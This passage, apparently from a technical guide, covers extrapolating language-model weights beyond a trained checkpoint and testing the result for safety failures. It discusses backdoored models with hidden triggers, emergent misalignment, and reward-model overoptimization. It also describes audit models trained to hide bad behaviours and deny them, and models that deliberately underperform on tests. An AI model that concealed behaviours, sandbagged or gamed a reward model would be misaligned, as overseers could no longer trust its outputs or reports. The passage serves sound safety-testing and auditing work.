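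The large values of α are therefore weak evidence for overshooting. Better evidence comes from the full run, which improved at α = 0.3, and from the twelve released models, for which the search stopped at 0.5. The 20% run scored better than full training, but on this estimate it did so by moving in a better direction rather than further.

### Can the size of the change predict the limit?

Zheng and colleagues attribute most of their failures to the weight change becoming too large, but their own runs suggest that size alone doesn't explain them. By the calculation above, the 40% run failed at α = 0.6, about 0.64 full runs from the SFT checkpoint, while the full run was still improving at 1.3 full runs. Even if distance grew only with the square root of the number of steps, the 40% run would have failed at about 1.0, still closer to the checkpoint than 1.3.

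In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how much random change a model can withstand. They added noise to all the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals of harmful requests. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. The researchers call the flat region a basin. Larger models had wider basins, while the scores of a model with 0.5 billion parameters declined smoothly.

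Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight of Qwen2.5 7B left the refusal score unchanged in more than 90% of directions, with 99% confidence. In ExPO's full run, DPO changed a typical weight by about 0.000006. The extrapolated models broke down after changes of roughly that size, over a thousand times smaller than the noise. The studies used different models and scores, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

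Direction probably explains much more of it. When Chen, Wei and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, even the smallest step they plotted destroyed every ability. They also extended the lines from Qwen2.5 7B through three fine-tuned versions, which is the same operation as weight extrapolation:

- The line through the developer's own long-context version behaved much like random noise.
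- The line through a version fine-tuned on Alpaca's general instructions had a narrower safe range.
- The line through a version fine-tuned for ten steps on harmful requests lost its refusals quickly, while knowledge, mathematics and coding held up.

A developer who tracked only mathematics and coding along the last line would have missed the failure.

Chen, Wei and colleagues also derive a guarantee that depends only on size. Suppose a model scores p when random noise with standard deviation σ is added to its weights. After any weight change with norm d, the noisy model scores at least

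Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to 50% at d ≈ 0.0038. Spread over 7 billion weights, that is a typical change of about 0.00000005, more than a hundred times smaller than the change in ExPO's full DPO run. The guarantee is too weak to be useful here because it has to cover the most damaging direction.

### Measures that take direction into account

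The Fisher information matrix F describes how quickly a model's output probabilities change when its weights move in each direction. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use it to estimate how much of a safety skill, such as refusing harmful requests, a weight change destroys. For a small change Δ, the loss is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F comes from prompts that test the skill. The derivation assumes that the starting model is already ideal at the skill. The loss then equals the KL divergence between its answers and the changed model's answers on those prompts.

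This loss grows with the square of the distance along a straight line. A step of α = 1 past the trained model causes 100 times the loss of a step of α = 0.1, so a harmless first step is only weak evidence that a longer one is safe.

Springer and colleagues turned the formula into an overlap score and tested it on seven fine-tuning datasets, using models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. When they trained all the weights, the score separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm, but it missed one harmful selection of Alpaca examples. When they trained with LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also finds that the shift in refusals depends on how sharp the most sensitive directions are and how much of the update lies along them.

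A developer planning to extrapolate already has Δθ, so they could calculate the overlap score before building a new model. The score could also help them choose between two weight differences. But multiplying a weight change by α always multiplies its score by α², so the score can't give the α at which a model will fail unless someone has already measured failures in similar models.

The square law also holds only near the starting point. In Google DeepMind's WARP experiments, KL divergence grew almost in proportion to distance, rather than to its square, along the line from the starting model to the trained one. KL divergence is still worth measuring at each step, on harmful requests as well as ordinary prompts, but it measures how much the answers have changed, not whether they are better.

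Springer and colleagues also argue that ordinary fine-tuning can curve into the sensitive directions even if its first steps avoid them. They prove that, under certain conditions, the safety loss then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, but they do not test this rate experimentally. Extrapolation follows a straight line, so it cannot curve into new directions, but it enlarges any movement along sensitive directions that Δθ already contains.

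Wang and colleagues found that weights stopped moving in straight lines near entropy collapse, when a model becomes so certain of each token that its answers lose their variety. They do not know whether this change or the collapse comes first. If the change comes first, a falling R² over recent checkpoints would also be a warning not to project any further.

No method so far gives the best α in advance. Wang and colleagues recommend tuning the ratio on validation data for each task, and Wei and colleagues say the window needs testing for each model family.

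### Why safety can fail suddenly

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" for the region around a model's weights in which the model stays safe. It measured safety along random directions and along lines between pairs of models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes these basins as having sharp edges, where safety collapses almost in a single step.

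Part of the suddenness comes from counting refusals. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever refusing is more likely than complying. As α grows, its probability of refusing falls from 95% to 80%, 65% and finally 48%. The model refuses at the first three settings and complies at the fourth, although the probability fell at every step. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that scores based on probabilities change smoothly. They argue that thresholds don't fully explain basins, because a model's wording often changes inside a basin while its final answer stays correct. Still, tracking the probability of a refusal should give earlier warning than counting refusals.

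*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* also suggests that many small updates may keep a model inside a basin that one large update would take it out of. That applies to training, where each update can change direction. In extrapolation along a fixed line, ten steps of 0.1 end at the same model as one step of 1. Small steps still help, because the developer can test the model after each one and decide whether to stop.

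### A search with a stopping rule

The following procedure starts once a few blends have confirmed that the score rises towards the trained model:

1. Before building any extrapolated model, set limits for the probability of refusing harmful requests, the share of answers that run out of tokens, average answer length and KL divergence from the earlier checkpoint.
2. Start at α = 0.05, then 0.1, and after that raise s by no more than 10% at a time.
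3. Test every model on the same prompts, including harmful requests, and record all of these measures along with the score.
4. Stop as soon as a model breaks a limit, even if its reward is still rising. Stop too if the score falls twice in a row or KL divergence jumps. Under the square law, a 10% increase in s should raise KL divergence by about 21%.
5. Take the highest-scoring model that passed and use half its α. If the score follows a parabola that peaks there, this keeps three-quarters of the gain from extrapolation.
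6. To go further, return to ordinary training and calculate a new weight difference.

The step sizes and the decision to halve α are judgement calls, and nobody has compared this rule with a plain search for the highest reward. In ExPO's 40% run, the rule would accept α ≈ 0.46, probably reject α ≈ 0.61 and settle on about 0.23. This would give up some reward for a wider margin before the collapse.

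Zheng and colleagues needed about five minutes on one GPU to test each value of α for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, testing the six or seven models needed to reach s = 1.6 would take a little over half an hour, and reaching s = 9 would take about two hours. Safety tests would add to both times. Larger steps would save time but could miss the usable range. For the 40% run, a search starting at α = 1 would have found only models worse than the original.

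## Testing an extrapolated model before using it

If the search stops in time, the developer has a model that writes normal text and scores higher than the checkpoint it came from. But the model has passed only the quick checks run during the search, so it still needs a full set of tests, even if both source checkpoints have already passed them.

### Two safe checkpoints can produce an unsafe model

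*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) reports a test on two checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, one from before RLVR and one from 5% of the way through it. Researchers at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, gave both models the same request to say something hurtful, and both refused in all 50,000 sampled answers. They then extrapolated from the first model's logits through the second's with α = 20, and the resulting model complied in 1 answer out of 25.

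An extrapolated model can fail a test that the checkpoints from before and after training both pass, because extrapolation multiplies the odds of an answer by roughly the same factor for every unit of α. Suppose training raises the chance of a harmful answer from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Both checkpoints would probably pass a test with 1,000 samples. Training multiplied the odds by about 100, so extrapolating with α = 1 multiplies them by roughly 100 again, which raises the chance to about 1 in 100. At α = 2, the model gives the harmful answer about half the time.

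Goodfire extrapolated a model's outputs rather than its weights. Extrapolating the weights gives the same result only if the logits change almost linearly with the weights. If they don't, the rate of harmful answers could be lower or higher than with output extrapolation, and a developer can't find out which by testing the source checkpoints.

### Why a high reward is not enough

ExPO picks the α whose model has the highest reward score, so part of that score may be luck. If five models were equally good, the highest of their five measured averages would be too high by about 1.2 standard errors. Suppose the rewards of single answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. An average over 1,000 prompts then has a standard error of 0.06, so the chosen model would look about 0.07 points better than it is. ExPO's 20% run gained 1.71 points, far too much for luck to explain.

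Zheng and colleagues also measured reward on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, which played no part in choosing α. If luck had inflated the gains, they should have shrunk on the new prompts. They grew instead:

| Model after ExPO | Reward gain, prompts used to pick α | Reward gain, AlpacaEval prompts | Final reward, AlpacaEval | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% run | 2.23 | 2.60 | 6.57 | 16.3% |
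| 20% run | 1.71 | 2.25 | 6.95 | 21.3% |
| 40% run | 0.50 | 0.98 | 6.75 | 16.6% |
| 100% run | – | 0.36 | 6.52 | 20.2% |

More seriously, new prompts don't remove the reward model's biases, such as its probable preference for longer answers. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the extrapolated 40% model still has a higher reward than the extrapolated 100% model, but its length-controlled win rate is 3.6 points lower.

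In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimized a language model against a small reward model, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose at first and then fell. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi found in 2025 that the damage from such overoptimization can persist through later rounds of RLHF. Zheng and colleagues suspect that Storm-7B collapsed under extrapolation because it had overfitted to its reward model.

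A search for the highest reward can therefore go past the point where the model is actually best. Suppose the reward gained at ratio s is 1.2s − 0.2s², but a third of the initial slope comes from raising the reward model's score in ways that people don't value. The real gain is then 0.8s − 0.2s².

| | Trained model (s = 1) | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured reward gain | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
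| Real gain | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The search would choose s = 3 and show the gain almost doubling, even though the extrapolated model would be no better than the trained one. Testing more values of α or using more prompts would only locate the wrong peak more precisely. The developer needs a judge with different biases, and preferably some human judges.

### The alignment tax

Preference training often lowers a model's scores on other tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. Zheng and colleagues measured this tax on six benchmarks of knowledge, everyday reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness, and found that ExPO increased it in most cases.

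In the shortened runs, DPO raised scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and lowered them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Extrapolation made both changes larger. To first order, a two-point drop should become a seven-point drop at α = 2.5. For the twelve released models, ExPO usually added less to the drop, which makes sense because none of them used an α above 0.5.

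Part of the alignment tax may come from the format of the tests. Zheng and colleagues note that these benchmarks present questions differently from the chat format used in AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. A model could therefore lose points on GSM8K because it handles the unfamiliar format less well, without getting worse at mathematics. Running GSM8K again in the chat format would show whether the test format explains the drop.

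The improvement on TruthfulQA is encouraging, but a model that avoids popular misconceptions can still agree with a user's mistake. In Olmo 3, sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. A developer who extrapolates a DPO model should test for sycophancy separately.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Zheng and colleagues tested ExPO on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and the six benchmarks above. They did not test refusals of harmful requests, sycophancy, calibration, long tasks that use tools, or rare failures. Comparisons of RELEX, AlphaRL and NExt with full training rely on mathematics scores, plus a poker game for AlphaRL, so they don't show whether the extrapolated models still refuse dangerous requests.

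Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Extrapolation may harm it by making the model more confident without giving it any new knowledge. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on one type of yes-or-no question, and training raised its probability for the chosen answer from 70% to 80%. Extrapolating the logits with α = 1 raises this to 87%. The model still picks the same answers, so its accuracy stays at 75%, and its confidence is now 12 percentage points too high.

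Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, can fail because of errors that would hardly show up in a chat benchmark. Suppose extrapolation raises the chance of a badly formed command from 0.5% to 2% per step. Few people would notice the change in a single reply, but over 50 steps the chance of finishing without such an error falls from 78% to 36%.

### Amplifying a change to find rare behaviour

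Developers can also use extrapolation to look for problems. Goodfire's method, model diff amplification, samples each token from

logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before),

where "before" and "after" refer to a stage of training. This is output-level extrapolation with s = 1 + α. If training made some bad behaviour slightly more likely, amplification can make it common enough to appear in a small sample.

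One Goodfire experiment studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked it what to do about an annoying husband. Amplification made harmful answers, such as a suggestion to get a gun, 10 to 300 times as common, depending on the mixture.

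In another experiment, researchers used a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a secret trigger. With the trigger, the model repeated a hateful phrase. The researchers left the trigger out, but amplification still made the phrase 100 times as common.

| Experiment | α | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate | Amplified samples for a 95% chance of one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
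| 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | about 90 |
| First 5% of RLVR | 20 | none in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | about 75 |
| Backdoor without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | about 150 |

Without amplification, a 95% chance of seeing one example would take about 30,000 samples in the medical experiment and 15,000 in the backdoor one.

The RLVR experiment also works as a forecast of the full run. If the logits change at a steady rate, an α of 20 applied at 5% of the run corresponds to 21 × 5% = 105% of it, just past the end. The fully trained model complied with the request in 1 answer out of 100, and the amplified model in 1 out of 25, so amplification found a real effect of the full run but overestimated its frequency fourfold. The experiment tested one request on one small model, so other forecasts could be much further off.

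The method can also miss problems. It found the backdoor because the model occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger, and a better-hidden backdoor might leave no trace to amplify. If α is too large, the answers stop making sense before the behaviour appears. Goodfire also warns that rates measured after amplification overestimate how common a behaviour is.

The medical result should alarm a developer considering weight extrapolation, because its α of 0.3 is the value ExPO's search chose for the fully trained DPO model. Making harmful answers 300 times as common is useful in an audit, where only researchers read them, but a deployed model would give them to users. Even a smaller step might not be safe. If the logarithm of the rate rose linearly from α = 0 to 0.3, each increase of 0.1 multiplied the rate by about 7, so α = 0.1 would give 1 harmful answer in 1,400.

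At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has used the technique before a release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) has a section on it and recommends making audits of a model's internal workings a standard part of safety testing before release.

### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

After finding a bad behaviour, a developer needs to know how often the model will produce it in normal use. If the behaviour appears in none of n test answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Seeing it in none of 2,000 answers therefore rules out only rates above about 1 in 670.

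Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimated the rates of rare failures from models that fail more often. They blended the logits of Qwen3 4B with those of a version modified not to refuse, and measured how often the model complied with a harmful request at several blends. The logarithm of the compliance rate followed a nearly straight line, so they extended that line to estimate the original model's rate. They could distinguish requests the model sometimes complied with from ones it always refused, using up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. The straight line is only an observed pattern, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

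Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need labels at only one point on the line. Their method has three steps:

1. Amplify the difference between two checkpoints in the direction that makes the failure more common.
2. Sample answers at several strengths without labelling them, and use their KL divergence to choose a strength α* just before the failure rate levels off.
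3. Label about 1,000 new answers at α*. Their failure rate is P(α*), and the token probabilities of the failing answers give the slope g of log P.

The slope comes from an exact identity. For each failing answer, the two models' token probabilities show how fast its log-probability changes with α. The average over all failing answers is the slope of log P at that point. The estimate for any other strength β is then

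P(β) ≈ P(α*) · exp(g(β − α*)).

If 12% of answers fail at α* = 4 and the slope is 1.5, the estimate for α = 0 is 0.12 × e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 3,400.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested this on coding tasks where a model might write insecure programs. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling, including some rates below 1 in 10,000. The worst two were about five times too high and eight times too low. All the tests used versions of Qwen3 8B writing short programs, and rates may be harder to estimate in long conversations.

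The same sample can provide a second estimate through importance sampling, which weights each failing answer according to how likely the original model was to write it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with deliberately unsafe versions of a model and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Importance sampling works badly when the amplified model fails in different ways from the original. On one coding task, the importance-sampling estimate was about 77 times too low because the amplified model never wrote the insecure programs that the original did. A large gap between the two estimates is a reason to sample more answers directly.

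To apply ALE to an extrapolated model, a developer could amplify the difference between the SFT checkpoint and the extrapolated model, then estimate the failure rate at α = 0. Since α = 0 corresponds to the extrapolated model itself, the estimate doesn't depend on weights and logits extrapolating in the same way. If extrapolation made the failure rarer, the developer would amplify in the opposite direction.

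### Inspecting the change directly

Amplification requires prompts that might elicit the behaviour. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) does not require such prompts. It runs both models on about 1,000 ordinary web texts and records which tokens' logits rose most at each position. The tokens recorded most often are clues to what the model learned.

They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The list included tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" was near the top, and one of the beliefs was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The method never samples from amplified logits, so it can't fail by producing gibberish.

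Extrapolating logits multiplies every difference from the earlier model by 1 + α, which keeps the differences in the same order. If extrapolating weights did the same, ranking tokens by these differences would give the same list for the trained and extrapolated models. New tokens on the extrapolated model's list would mean that extrapolation had changed the model in some other way, and would suggest topics for further tests.

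A developer can also compare the weight difference with a direction known to be bad. Fierro and Roger, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026), made an "evil" direction w in the same way as their sycophancy direction. They then calculated its cosine similarity with the weight changes from other fine-tuning runs:

cos(Δθ, w) = (Δθ · w) / (‖Δθ‖ ‖w‖).

Runs on data that causes emergent misalignment had higher similarities than runs on harmless data, with a few exceptions. The method did not require finding a prompt on which the model misbehaved, but Fierro and Roger call the evidence preliminary.

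Cosine similarity has a serious weakness as a test of extrapolation, because it ignores length. The total change (1 + α)Δθ has the same cosine as Δθ, whether α is 0.1 or 10. The distance moved along the bad direction does grow, however:

(1 + α)(Δθ · w) / ‖w‖.

Developers should also track this distance. They can calculate it before building the extrapolated model, but to choose a limit they would need examples of models that had moved too far.

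### Models trained to describe their own changes

A few research groups have trained models to answer questions about how fine-tuning changed them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of fine-tuned models, each trained to mention a particular topic only after a secret code. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these models name its topic.

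The answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy on models the adapter had not been trained with, compared with 1.21 for simply asking the model. But when Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the secret codes, it failed on all 100 test cases for each of five base models. The topic adapter was also nearly useless on models fine-tuned on news stories, so it had not learned to describe changes in general.

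In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and a much wider range of behaviours. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden bad behaviours and to deny having them. An AI agent investigating these models identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% of the time with the next-best tool.

False alarms are common. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperform on certain tests, 33% of the answers described behaviour of that kind, but so did 16% of answers from other models that had no such behaviour. A single answer reporting such behaviour is therefore weak evidence. A developer could get a baseline by asking the SFT checkpoint the same questions.

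The accuracy of these adapters on extrapolated models is unknown, since their training examples came from ordinary fine-tuning. *WaXup* (2026) adds averages of several fine-tuned models to the training examples, and a developer could try adding extrapolated models too. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to extend the approach to unintended changes, which matter most here because a developer rarely knows every side effect contained in Δθ.

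### A test plan

The plan below starts with the tests that need fewer resources, so that a bad model fails early. It assumes the developer has already chosen α. The limits depend on what the model is for, and the developer should write them down before seeing any results.

| Step | Test | Do not deploy if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate answers to ordinary prompts using the exact weights and settings that users will get. | Unfinished, repetitive or very long answers exceed their limits. |
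| 2 | Have people, and a judge unrelated to the reward model, compare the answers with the trained model's on new prompts. | Reward rose but the new judges don't prefer the extrapolated model. |
| 3 | Test knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness in the SFT, trained and extrapolated models. | An important score falls below its limit, or falls by much more than α times the change from training. |
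| 4 | Test harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, sycophancy and calibration. | Any result is worse than the trained model's by more than the agreed margin. |
| 5 | Run long tasks with tools in an isolated environment. | The model takes more forbidden actions or fails more often than the trained model. |
| 6 | Amplify the difference between the SFT and extrapolated models, and read the answers. | A dangerous behaviour appears and nobody has estimated its rate. |
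| 7 | Estimate the rate of each dangerous behaviour, then check it with direct samples. | The upper end of the estimate is above the limit. |

To first order, extrapolation should change performance on a task by α times as much as training did, so step 3 compares the actual change with that forecast. If performance falls much more than forecast, the forecast has failed on that task and may also have failed on untested ones.

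Small tests can't support these decisions. A developer needs about 1,100 harmful requests for each model to have a good chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 98% to 96%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers without a failure. The limit in step 7 should depend on how many people will use the model, because at a million answers a day, even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten failures a day.

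If the model fails a step, the developer could try a smaller α and test again. But the results on the first set of prompts will then have influenced the choice of α, just as the reward score did, so a good result on the same prompts is less convincing the second time. The developer should keep a separate set of prompts for the final check and use it only once. If the model with the smaller α fails too, the developer can still use the trained checkpoint.
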